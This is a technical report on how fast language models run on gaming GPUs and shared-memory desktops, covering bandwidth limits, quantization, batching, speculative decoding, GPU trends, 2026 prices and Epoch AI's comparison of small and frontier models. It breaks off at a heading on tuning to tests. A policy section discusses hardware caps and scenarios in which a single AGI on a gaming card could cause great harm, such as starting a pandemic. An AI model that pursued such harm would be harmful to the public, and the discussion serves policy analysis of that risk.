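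Part of the shortfall is because no card reads at its full rated bandwidth. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5080 at 960 gigabytes per second, but Qiu and colleagues measured 801 when the card was only copying data. The card ran a 13.1-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-27B at 56 tokens per second, which is 77% of the limit calculated from the rated bandwidth and 92% of the limit calculated from the measured bandwidth.

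Another cause is the delay in starting each step. Writing one token takes hundreds of small calculations, and the PC's processor has to launch each of them on the GPU. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that this delay matters most on fast chips, which finish each calculation sooner. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a slow L4 reached 81% of its limit and an H100 reached 27%. When Chen let the GPU replay a recorded sequence of launches, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. The H100 was still at about a third of its limit, so launch delays don't explain the whole gap. Of Chen's four chips, the L40S is closest to an RTX 4090 in memory bandwidth, at 864 gigabytes per second, and it reached 72% of its limit without the replay.

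Quantization can also save less time than the file size suggests, because the chip has to unpack the parameters before it can use them. On the L4, Chen's model wrote 16 tokens per second at 16 bits. Three ways of running it at 4 bits gave 17, 22 and 58 tokens per second, although each should have cut the data read per token by about three-quarters. On an Apple M4 Max laptop, Qiu and colleagues reduced Qwen3.8-27B from 17.6 gigabytes to 7.3, but its speed rose only from 20.5 to 23.6 tokens per second. Two-thirds of the bandwidth limit is a reasonable guess for the speed of a conventional 4-bit model on a gaming card, but the actual speed can be very different depending on the software.

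### Idle arithmetic and batching

When a model stored at 4 bits per parameter generates a single stream of text, the card does about 4 FLOP for every byte it reads. An RTX 5090's matrix circuits can do about 210 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or 117 FLOP in the time the card takes to read one byte, so generating the text uses about 3% of their capacity.

Speed gains from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 suggest that language models are limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic. The 5090 has 78% more bandwidth but can do only about 34% more arithmetic per second. Language models ran 72% faster on it on average in nikolasent's tests, but an AI video-editing system in *Inverting the Streaming-Diffusion Bottleneck* (2026), which is limited mainly by arithmetic, ran 35% faster.

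Batching uses the idle circuits, because replies to ten users need ten times as much arithmetic as one reply but only one reading of the parameters. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives that, with 16-bit parameters, the number of FLOP a chip performs for each byte it reads equals the number of texts it writes at once. With 4-bit parameters it performs four times as many, so an RTX 5090 would need to write about 29 texts at once to use all its 16-bit arithmetic. A data-centre chip needs many more. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists NVIDIA's B200 at 8,000 gigabytes per second and 9,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s, or 1,125 FLOP per byte, so serving one user would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

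In practice the gain levels off earlier, partly because the GPU must read a separate cache for each text. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 16 to 64, total output rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second, while the average speed per request fell from 56 to 26 tokens per second.

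Batching makes data-centre tokens cheap. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens per second across all its users produces a million tokens for about 28 cents, even with a 70-billion-parameter model. An RTX 5090 generating a single stream at 62 tokens per second takes four and a half hours to produce a million. At its full 575 watts and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs 31 cents. The purchase price of a $2,000 card would add 51 cents per million tokens if the card ran day and night for two years, or about $12 if it ran for only an hour a day over the same period.

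Knoop and Holtmann seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but their result applies to a company with many employees or customers using the same machine. They estimate that electricity for a million tokens costs between 0.1 and 4 cents, 40 to 200 times less than budget cloud services charge, and that the hardware pays for itself in under four months. Their cards were serving up to 256 requests at once, and they based the payback estimate on 30 million tokens a day. A single stream at 62 tokens per second produces only 5.4 million a day, even if it never stops.

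One person can get the same benefit only by running many agents at once, and memory limits how many can run. If eight agents shared the 45,000 tokens of cache that fit beside an 18-gigabyte model on an RTX 5090, each would get about 5,600. With 29 agents, each would get about 1,550, which is too little for most agent work. A smaller model leaves more room for the cache. The job also has to divide into independent parts, because batching doesn't make any single agent faster.

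### Reading less, or checking several tokens at once

A mixture of experts reads only its active parameters for each token, so it can be much faster than a conventional model of the same file size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 4.2 billion are active, and takes up 12.1 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues ran it at 230 tokens per second on the RTX 5080, about four times the speed of the 13.1-gigabyte Qwen3.8-27B. The limit set by reading its active parameters is about 330. Mixtures of experts often fall further below their limits than conventional models do, probably because launch delays and other fixed overheads matter more when there is less to read. On the M4 Max laptop, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 3.5 billion active parameters, reached 81 tokens per second, less than half its limit.

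Speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing its parameters. A small draft model first predicts the next few tokens. The large model then processes all the predicted tokens in a single pass, as it would in prefill, so it reads its parameters only once. The software keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and replaces that one with a token from the large model. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the text is statistically the same as if the large model had generated it alone. The extra arithmetic adds little time because the circuits would otherwise be idle. Some models, including Qwen3.8-27B, can draft their own next tokens without a separate draft model.

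The gain from speculative decoding depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts. *Inference & Performance* (2026) tested a drafting method called DFlash2 with a 27-billion-parameter model on two RTX 5090s, and each pass of the large model yielded between 3.3 and 5.6 tokens. For one RTX 5090, it cites a published speed of 206 tokens per second, nearly four times the 55 that Hessling measured for a model of the same size without drafting. The two tests used different software and perhaps different precisions, so drafting may not account for all of the difference. Drafting is also a recent improvement on this card. In April 2026, Hessling hoped it would bring 85 to 120 tokens per second, but every method he tried failed to run (*Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*).

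Speculative decoding speeds up predictable text the most. The two-card machine peaked at 334 tokens per second when extracting data into a fixed format, but averaged 156 when reasoning about 16,000-token documents. The technique helps a mixture of experts less, because the guessed tokens may go to different experts and the card then has to read more parameters. It also helps less in a busy data centre, where batching already uses much of the spare arithmetic capacity.

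### Keeping part of the model in PC memory

A gaming PC's ordinary memory delivers around 90 gigabytes per second, about a twentieth of an RTX 5090's bandwidth, so even a small overflow from the card slows a model considerably. For example, if the PC must read 26.6 gigabytes of model and cache for each token, and a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 has room for 22 of them, the card takes 22 milliseconds to read its share. The PC's processor then takes 51 milliseconds to read the remaining 4.6 gigabytes from ordinary memory. This limits the speed to about 14 tokens per second, compared with 38 if everything fitted on the card.

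Mixture-of-experts models slow down less when they don't fit in the card's memory. The software can keep the attention parts on the card and leave most experts in ordinary memory, where the processor reads only the few used for each token. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* reports 44 tokens per second on a 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti. At 4 bits, that model's parameters take more than 17 gigabytes, so some of them must have been outside the card's memory. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b takes 63 gigabytes but uses only about 3.1 gigabytes per token. Even if the PC read all 3.1 gigabytes from ordinary memory, it could write up to 29 tokens per second.

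The method fails for the largest models. Reading Mistral Large 4's 24.5 gigabytes of active parameters at 90 gigabytes per second takes 0.27 seconds, so the model generates fewer than 4 tokens per second. This speed requires more than 525 gigabytes of memory for the rest of the model, which hardly any gaming PC has. Reading the active parameters from a disk instead, at 7 gigabytes per second, would take 3.5 seconds per token.

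### Several cards

A second identical card doubles the memory but not necessarily the speed. The simplest arrangement puts the first half of the layers on one card and the second half on the other. Each token has to pass through both halves in order, so one card is idle while the other works, and a single stream of text runs no faster than it would on one card with enough memory.

The alternative is to split every layer, so that both cards read their shares at the same time. This can nearly double the bandwidth, but the cards have to combine their results at every layer. GeForce RTX 4090s and 5090s have no dedicated link for this and communicate through the PC's expansion slots. *Inference & Performance* reports 286 tokens per second for two RTX 5090s, 39% more than the 206 it cites for one. In Knoop and Holtmann's test with 16 to 64 requests, two cards were slower than one.

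Data centres face the same problem, although their chips have much faster links. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how quickly different accelerators could run a 70-billion-parameter model. Chips from the company Groq were among the best choices for decode only when the estimate left out the delay from communication between chips. Nineteen gaming cards might hold Mistral Large 4, but adding their bandwidths together would greatly overestimate how fast they would run it.

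### Desktop machines with shared memory

In some desktop computers, the processor and the graphics circuits share one large pool of memory. This pool holds far more than a gaming card's memory and is faster than a gaming PC's ordinary memory. But in most of these machines, it has much less bandwidth than the memory on an RTX 5090.

| Machine | Shared memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit at 18 GB per token |
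|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Strix Halo | 128 | 273 | 15 |
| NVIDIA GB10 | 128 | 273 | 15 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 | 546 | 30 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 | 1,200 | 67 |

The bandwidths come from Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* and, for the M5 Ultra, from Apple (2026). The cheapest Strix Halo machine with 128 gigabytes of memory cost $3,500 in late November 2026, and a GB10 machine in stock cost $7,901, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). An M5 Ultra with 256 gigabytes cost at least $12,300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*.

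These machines suit large mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read little of it per token. For gpt-oss-120b, a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second allows up to 88 tokens per second. Bandwidth doesn't fully determine speed here either. The M4 Max has twice the bandwidth of a GB10, but Tom's Hardware found it only 1.5 times as fast with this model.

Conventional models are slower. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* measured Qwen3.8-27B at 21 to 24 tokens per second on a Strix Halo machine and 26 to 31 on one with NVIDIA's newer RTX Spark chip. The Strix Halo result is above the limit of about 16 tokens per second for a 17.6-gigabyte file, so the test must have used speculative decoding or a smaller file. Batching raises the total speed here too, but the speed for each user stays low. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports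 tests in which the fastest machine for a single user generated 19.8 tokens per second. With eight simultaneous requests, a different machine had the highest total, 40 tokens per second, or 5 for each request.

Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits would be slightly too large even for the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio. At 3.5 bits it would take about 460 gigabytes and leave some room for the cache. Memory bandwidth would then limit it to 56 tokens per second, provided the model still worked well at that precision.

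### Waiting for a long input

In prefill, arithmetic sets the pace:

prefill time = FLOP needed for the whole input ÷ FLOP/s that the card really achieves

In Qiu and colleagues' measurements, decode speed roughly tracked bandwidth and prefill speed roughly tracked arithmetic speed. The RTX 5080 had 2.1 times the M4 Max laptop's measured bandwidth and was 2.2 times as fast at decode. It had 8.5 times the laptop's measured arithmetic speed and was 7.2 times as fast at prefill. Quantizing the parameters further therefore does little to speed up prefill. The 4-bit models were usually slightly slower at prefill than the 8-bit ones, even though they were faster at decode.

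For a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a 30,000-token document takes 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP for the parameters and nearly another 10<sup>15</sup> for attention. At its rated 210 trillion FLOP/s, an RTX 5090 would take about 14 seconds to do this before the reply began, or 28 seconds at half that speed. A 200-token reply at 62 tokens per second would then take only 3 more seconds.

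Slower machines can take minutes to read a long prompt. In the test that AI-Radar describes, the RTX 5060 Ti took 87 seconds to read 99,961 tokens, or 1,154 per second, with a model that had only about 3 billion active parameters. The M4 Max laptop, running an 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B, started at 239 tokens per second and slowed to 162 with 16,384 tokens already in context. At the slower rate, 100,000 tokens would take more than ten minutes.

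Reading speed matters for agents because they read so much. Tom's Hardware used a test that replays recorded agent work, and most of that work was reading input. Even with a key-value cache, an agent still has to read each new file or web page. A shared-memory machine that writes at an acceptable speed may therefore still run an agent slowly.

### From tokens per second to hours

Once the model has read its input, the remaining time is the number of output tokens divided by the generation speed. The table compares a hard reasoning problem, whose solution takes 32,000 tokens, with a very large agent task that takes 10 million output tokens.

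| Setup | Tokens per second | Reasoning problem | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 from PC memory, at the bandwidth limit | 3.7 | 2.4 hours | 32 days |
| A home model at a moderate speed | 30 | 18 minutes | 93 hours |
| 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 | 62 | 9 minutes | 45 hours |
| 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, with speculative decoding | 206 | 3 minutes | 13 hours |

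These times leave out prefill, the slowdown as the text grows, and any time spent waiting for tools. A task with 10 million output tokens would also be far larger than fixing one of the software bugs in Bai and colleagues' tests, where most tokens were repeated input.

At GPT-5's rate of token use on METR's tasks, 10 million tokens correspond to 10 to 100 hours of a person's work. If a home model could do the same work with as many tokens, all of them output, it would need 93 hours at 30 tokens per second. That is about as long as a person would take at best and nine times as long at worst, although the model could run overnight. A weaker model may need more attempts, and a failed attempt takes as long to generate as a successful one.

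## Comparing generations of consumer GPUs

A faster card would shorten these times, and one with more memory could run larger models. Since 2017, NVIDIA has released a new top gaming card about every two years, and as of December 2026 the RTX 5090 is still the newest. The table gives NVIDIA's ratings for each card, with the H100 data-centre chip for comparison. One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s.

| Card | Launch | Launch price | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ordinary 32-bit TFLOP/s | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | Fewest bits in fast floating-point arithmetic | Power (W) |
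|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | $699 | 11 | 484 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 32 | 250 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 | 11 | 616 | 13.4 | 53.8 | 16 | 250 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 24 | 936 | 35.6 | 71 | 16 | 350 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 24 | 1,008 | 82.6 | 165 | 8 | 450 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 32 | 1,792 | 105 | 210 | 4 | 575 |
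| H100 | 2022 | no list price | 80 | 3,350 | 67 | 990 | 8 | 700 |

The H100 does six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the RTX 4090, which came out the same year, but has only a little over three times the memory and bandwidth. Newer data-centre chips are much further ahead. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory and reads 23,300 gigabytes per second, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. Both figures are about 13 times those of the RTX 5090.

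### How to read the FLOP/s columns

Each of a GPU's ordinary cores can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so:

ordinary FLOP/s = cores × clock cycles per second × 2

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores and a top clock speed of 2.41 billion cycles per second, which comes to 105 TFLOP/s at two operations per core per cycle. Byrnes's figure of 83 TFLOP/s for the RTX 4090 also assumes the top clock speed. The 73 TFLOP/s in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* is the 4090's speed at its lower base clock.

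Since the RTX 2080 Ti, the cards have also had matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. These multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation. The GTX 1080 Ti has none and is very slow at 16-bit arithmetic, so software uses its 32-bit circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that, across AI hardware, 16-bit matrix units are roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The ratio is 15 on the H100 but only two on gaming cards since the RTX 3090.

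The ratio is low partly because NVIDIA halves the speed of these units on gaming cards when they keep running totals in 32 bits. A 16-bit total is faster but less accurate. Above 2,048, 16-bit values are two apart, so adding 1 to a total of 2,048 leaves it unchanged. The table assumes 32-bit totals. With 16-bit totals, the RTX 4090 reaches 330 TFLOP/s and the RTX 5090 reaches 419.

Ratings may also assume *sparsity*, a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The matrix units can skip the zeros and finish in half the time. Ordinary models don't have this pattern, so the GPU rental company GMI Cloud advises buyers to use the dense figure, which doesn't assume sparsity.

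Finally, speed figures are comparable only at the same precision, which is the number of bits used for each value. Baseten, another cloud company, explains that speed generally doubles each time the precision halves.

NVIDIA's page for the RTX 5090 advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is 16 times the 210 in the table. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for a factor of two. The remaining factor of two arises because NVIDIA halves the speed of 16-bit arithmetic but not 4-bit. The page also lists 318 TFLOPS, but this is for the ray-tracing circuits used in games. The table's dense 16-bit figure comes from listings such as Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), which gives 209.5.

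Lower precision explains much of the growth that NVIDIA advertises. The RTX 5090 is rated at 3,352 AI TOPS, 2.5 times the RTX 4090's 1,321. But the 4090's rating is for 8-bit arithmetic and the 5090's is for 4-bit, which accounts for a factor of two. At equal precision, the 5090 is only 27% faster, with a third more cores and a slightly lower clock speed. The difference between advertised and equal-precision growth is larger over a longer period. The 5090's rating is 31 times the 108 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA listed for the RTX 2080 Ti's matrix units, but the increase is 3.9-fold at equal precision and without sparsity.

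4-bit arithmetic is faster, but few home users benefit from it. According to GMI Cloud, the chip has to support the format, the software has to use it, and the model has to tolerate the loss of precision. Most home users quantize only the parameters, so their cards still multiply at 16 bits. Even with 4-bit arithmetic, they would mainly save time on prefill.

### Which quantities have grown

The RTX 5090 has 2.9 times the memory of the GTX 1080 Ti, which came out 7.9 years earlier. That is a growth rate of 14% a year, since 1.14 multiplied by itself 7.9 times is about 2.9. The rates depend on which card one starts from:

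| Yearly growth up to the RTX 5090 | From the GTX 1080 Ti | From the RTX 2080 Ti | From the RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 14% | 18% | 7% |
| Bandwidth | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 45% | 24% | 28% |

Memory has grown slowest, or tied for slowest, whichever starting point is used. Most of its growth came in 2020, when NVIDIA went from 11 gigabytes to 24. At the 2017–2025 rates, ordinary arithmetic doubles every two and a half years, bandwidth every four and memory every five. Epoch AI found similar rates for AI hardware in general, with arithmetic doubling every 2.3 years, bandwidth every 4.1 and memory every four.

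The slow growth in memory is partly a commercial choice. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit connection to its memory, and each memory chip uses 32 bits of it, so the card has 16 chips. Each chip holds 2 gigabytes, for a total of 32. Chips of 3 gigabytes would raise the total to 48 with no other change to the layout. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card based on the same GPU, has 96 gigabytes.

If memory kept growing at 14% a year from the 5090's 32 gigabytes, a top gaming card would reach 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's upper limit for how much information a person has stored, in 2033. At the 7% of recent years, it would take until 2042. Even at the faster rate, no gaming card would hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits until 2045. These dates are rough because they are extrapolated from only five cards. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 increased the size of the models that fit on a card about as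 much as ten years of memory growth at 14% would, but going below 4 bits rarely works, because most models fail at 2 bits.

The cards' prices and power use have also grown. The next table shows each card's arithmetic speed, in billions of ordinary FLOP/s, divided by its launch price and by its power rating.

| Card | Memory per $1,000 (GB) | Arithmetic per dollar | Arithmetic per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
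| GTX 1080 Ti | 16 | 16 | 45 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 13 | 54 |
| RTX 3090 | 16 | 24 | 102 |
| RTX 4090 | 15 | 52 | 184 |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 52 | 182 |

Before inflation, $1,000 bought no more memory in 2025 than in 2017.

### Prices and supply in late 2026

At current prices, a dollar spent on an RTX 5090 buys far less computing power than it did at launch. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) puts the card at $9,400 in the United States in October, 4.7 times its launch price. That figure comes from TechSpot, which looks for the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) gives a lower price of about $6,900, taken from a Tom's Hardware tracker. In Germany, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200 in September, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000*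 (2026).

At $9,400, the RTX 5090 gives 3.4 gigabytes of memory per $1,000. The 16-gigabyte RTX 5080 has also more than doubled in price, to $2,200, but two of them have as much memory as a 5090 for less than half the price. Splitting a model between two cards has drawbacks, however. Even the GB10 desktop machine, with 128 gigabytes of slower memory, costs $7,901, less than a 5090. For a model run at home on a 5090 as a single stream of 62 tokens per second, day and night for two years, the card alone now costs $2.40 per million tokens, up from 51 cents.

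The cause is a shortage of memory chips. Data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make on the same production lines as ordinary memory and sell at a higher profit. Both are types of DRAM. Engadget reports a projection that AI data centres will take about 70% of the world's DRAM supply in 2026. It also cites a JP Morgan forecast that DRAM prices will rise by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. Three companies make about 90% of all DRAM, and the head of one of them, Micron, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

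Graphics card prices rose 35% overall in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* (2026) repeats a claim from a Chinese industry forum that NVIDIA will ship 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs between November 2026 and January 2027, after a larger cut in the first half of the year. NVIDIA has not commented.

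NVIDIA has not announced a successor to the RTX 5090 either, so all the information about one is rumour. A 24-gigabyte version of the RTX 5080 was supposedly due in January 2027, but TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* reports a claim that NVIDIA has cancelled it because the 3-gigabyte memory chips it needs have become too expensive. Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, reported a delay to the next full generation, based on one well-known leaker. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 60 всё-таки выйдут* reports that the same leaker was more optimistic on 1 December but gave no release date.

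### Whether GPUs have nearly stopped improving

Even if prices recover, future cards may not be much better. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on quantization, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs have almost no room left for improvement. In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from changes that engineers can make only once, such as adding matrix units, switching to faster memory, and going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4.

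The gaming cards don't support Dettmers's date. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which gains nothing from lower precision or matrix units, nearly quadrupled per dollar between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 4090. Dettmers could answer that part of this was another one-off change, because in the RTX 3090 NVIDIA let circuits that had handled only whole numbers do floating-point arithmetic as well. He has a better case from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. Arithmetic per dollar and per watt stayed flat, and the 5090 is faster mainly because it is a bigger chip that uses more power. But both cards use nearly the same manufacturing process, so the result could differ for the next generation.

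Data-centre hardware is still improving quickly. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two NVIDIA racks of 72 GPUs each, running a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The newer rack has at most 1.5 times the rated speed and costs 1.2 times as much to run, so based on rated speed it should do up to 1.25 times as much work per dollar. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times as much. It attributes the difference mainly to the newer rack's larger memory, which allows a more efficient way of dividing the model among the GPUs that doesn't fit on the older rack.

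Better software also raises GPU performance. In the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI training, NVIDIA's results improved by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

These results refute the claim that AI hardware as a whole has stopped improving. They are weaker evidence that individual chips are still improving, because much of the gain comes from how 72 chips work together. The owner of a gaming PC doesn't get that part of the gain, but can benefit from better software.

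### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published a new measure in November 2026 to address the same problem, that a chip's rated arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how much work it gets done. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison by FLOP/s. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary, explains that the measure, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the key-value cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips and support for low precision, as well as on arithmetic speed.

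Such long histories make memory far more important. The 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs 262,144 bytes of cache per token, so the cache for one request of this length takes 69 gigabytes. An H200, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory and could hold the 4-bit model and one request. A GB300 has about twice as much and could hold the model and three requests. An RTX 5090 couldn't hold even one request, although it might if the model used a much smaller cache.

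In Epoch AI's full model, one GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, a much larger advantage than its 8-bit arithmetic suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their total capacity for agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while their 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. The 90% range for the growth in capacity is 4.2 to 5.1, reflecting uncertainty about how many chips of each kind were sold. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the arithmetic.

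The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall equally far short, the growth rate is unaffected, but a check on one model can't establish that. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain from NVIDIA's next chip, the VR200, which it predicts will have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. This gives Dettmers some support, since part of the eightfold jump came from larger memory and lower precision, which won't improve as much every time.

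Gaming cards also compare differently under the index's approach. The RTX 5090 does arithmetic 27% faster than the RTX 4090, but with the same 18-gigabyte model loaded, it has memory left for three times as much text, or for three times as many agents with histories of the same length.

### Limits on hardware as a policy

Some people want governments to limit how much computing power anyone can have without oversight. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed restricting hardware that is capable of 15,840 TFLOP/s or more, or that is made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer. The first number is exactly 16 times the H100's 990 TFLOP/s, so it looks like a limit on groups of chips rather than single cards. Taken literally, the second condition would cover every card in the table and most phones.

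Reaching the limit takes 76 RTX 5090s at dense 16-bit precision but only five at NVIDIA's advertised 3,352 TOPS, so a regulator would need to specify the precision. The rule would also have to define what counts as one system. Seventy-six cards in one building are clearly a cluster, but the same cards in 76 homes, connected over the internet, might not be.

FLOP/s is also a poor measure of what a cluster can run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. But 75 RTX 5090s stay under the limit of 15,840 TFLOP/s and have 2,400 gigabytes, so they could hold the model, although slow connections between the cards would slow it down. The limit also allows 222 RTX 3090s, which have over 5,000 gigabytes. Six GB300s, which are newer data-centre chips, stay under the limit at about 2,500 TFLOP/s each, yet by Epoch AI's index they can serve as many agents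 as 48 H200s.

The limit restricts training much more. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which at 6 FLOP per parameter per token comes to about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A cluster at the limit would need about 230 days to do that at its full rated speed, and training usually runs well below that speed.

If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is probably enough for AGI, a limit of this size can't stop people from running one, because an RTX 4090 has about 1% of the permitted capacity. To prevent this, a government would have to set the limit about a hundred times lower and collect cards that people already own. The current limit might still keep anyone from creating AGI, but only if creating it takes far more computing than running it. Byrnes expects that many small groups could build one from scratch.

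*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* argues that a lower limit could be more dangerous than a higher one. An AGI that avoids harming others has to work out what belongs to them, while one that doesn't care about harming them can skip this. The smallest computer that can run a harmless AGI may therefore be larger than the smallest that can run a harmful one, and a limit between the two would permit only the harmful kind. One commenter objected that a randomly created superintelligence has almost no chance of being harmless, so any limit high enough to allow a superintelligence is fatal. The essay's author replied that the limit would matter even if that chance were only 10%. Another commenter suggested that research during a ban could shrink the gap. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, and estimates for AGI alone differ by a factor of thousands, so a government can't use the argument to choose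 a limit.

Even if one card is enough to run an AGI, limiting large clusters could still be useful, because a person's power also depends on how many copies they can run. Hardwareluxx reports that Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX, has 550,000 GB200 and GB300 accelerators. At 2,500 TFLOP/s each, they can do as much arithmetic as eight million RTX 4090s. Whoever controls a cluster of that size could run millions of AGIs for every one that a hobbyist runs at home, or run better ones, and could use them to find and block dangerous projects. A government that allowed large clusters only under supervision would prevent private actors from having that advantage.

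A lead in computing power helps more against some dangers than others. The side with a million times more computing power should usually win a contest over money, research or military strength. But a single AGI at Byrnes's threshold might be able to start a new pandemic, and defending against a pandemic can be much harder than starting one. The owner of the larger cluster would have to find that AGI among all the gaming PCs that could be running it before it acted.

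## Testing how capable the models that fit are

A top gaming card can hold a 4-bit model with a few tens of billions of parameters. In the most systematic test of how good such models are, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models overall, using releases up to August 2025.

### Epoch AI's comparison with the frontier

Epoch AI counted only models whose parameters could all fit in video memory at 4 bits. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and at 40 billion for the RTX 5090. This rule puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they usually perform worse than conventional models with the same total number of parameters. Users could run larger models by keeping part of the model in PC memory or quantizing it further, but Epoch AI thinks this would narrow the gap only modestly because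 these methods reduce speed or quality.

It then collected scores on four measures. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many tests, including those two, so the three results are not independent. LMArena is a website where people vote between two anonymous answers to their own question, and the votes are turned into Elo ratings like those used in chess.

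For each measure, Epoch AI plotted results by release date and fitted one straight line to the record-setting small models and another to the record-setting frontier models. The lag is the average time gap between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LMArena | 12.4 |

In July 2025, for example, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% a little over seven months earlier, in December 2024. The two models were also close on MMLU-Pro, at 82% and 84%, and on the Intelligence Index, at 51 and 52. At 4.5 bits per parameter, EXAONE takes up 18 gigabytes.

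A lag of seven months can still mean a large difference in ability. When EXAONE came out, the best GPQA Diamond score was 87%, from xAI's Grok 4, so EXAONE got twice as many questions wrong as Grok 4 did. The difference was smaller in conversation. The best small model on LMArena that summer had a rating of 1,382 and GPT-5 had 1,461, which means voters would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time.

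These lags are approximate. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so luck can easily move a score by three points. The frontier score rose from 42% in November 2023 to 87% in July 2025, or 2.2 points a month, so three points correspond to about six weeks of lag. The scores also came from different testers. Epoch AI tested the frontier models itself but took most of the small models' scores from Artificial Analysis. Where neither had tested a small model, Epoch AI used the developer's figure, which tends to be slightly higher.

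### Signs of tuning to the tests

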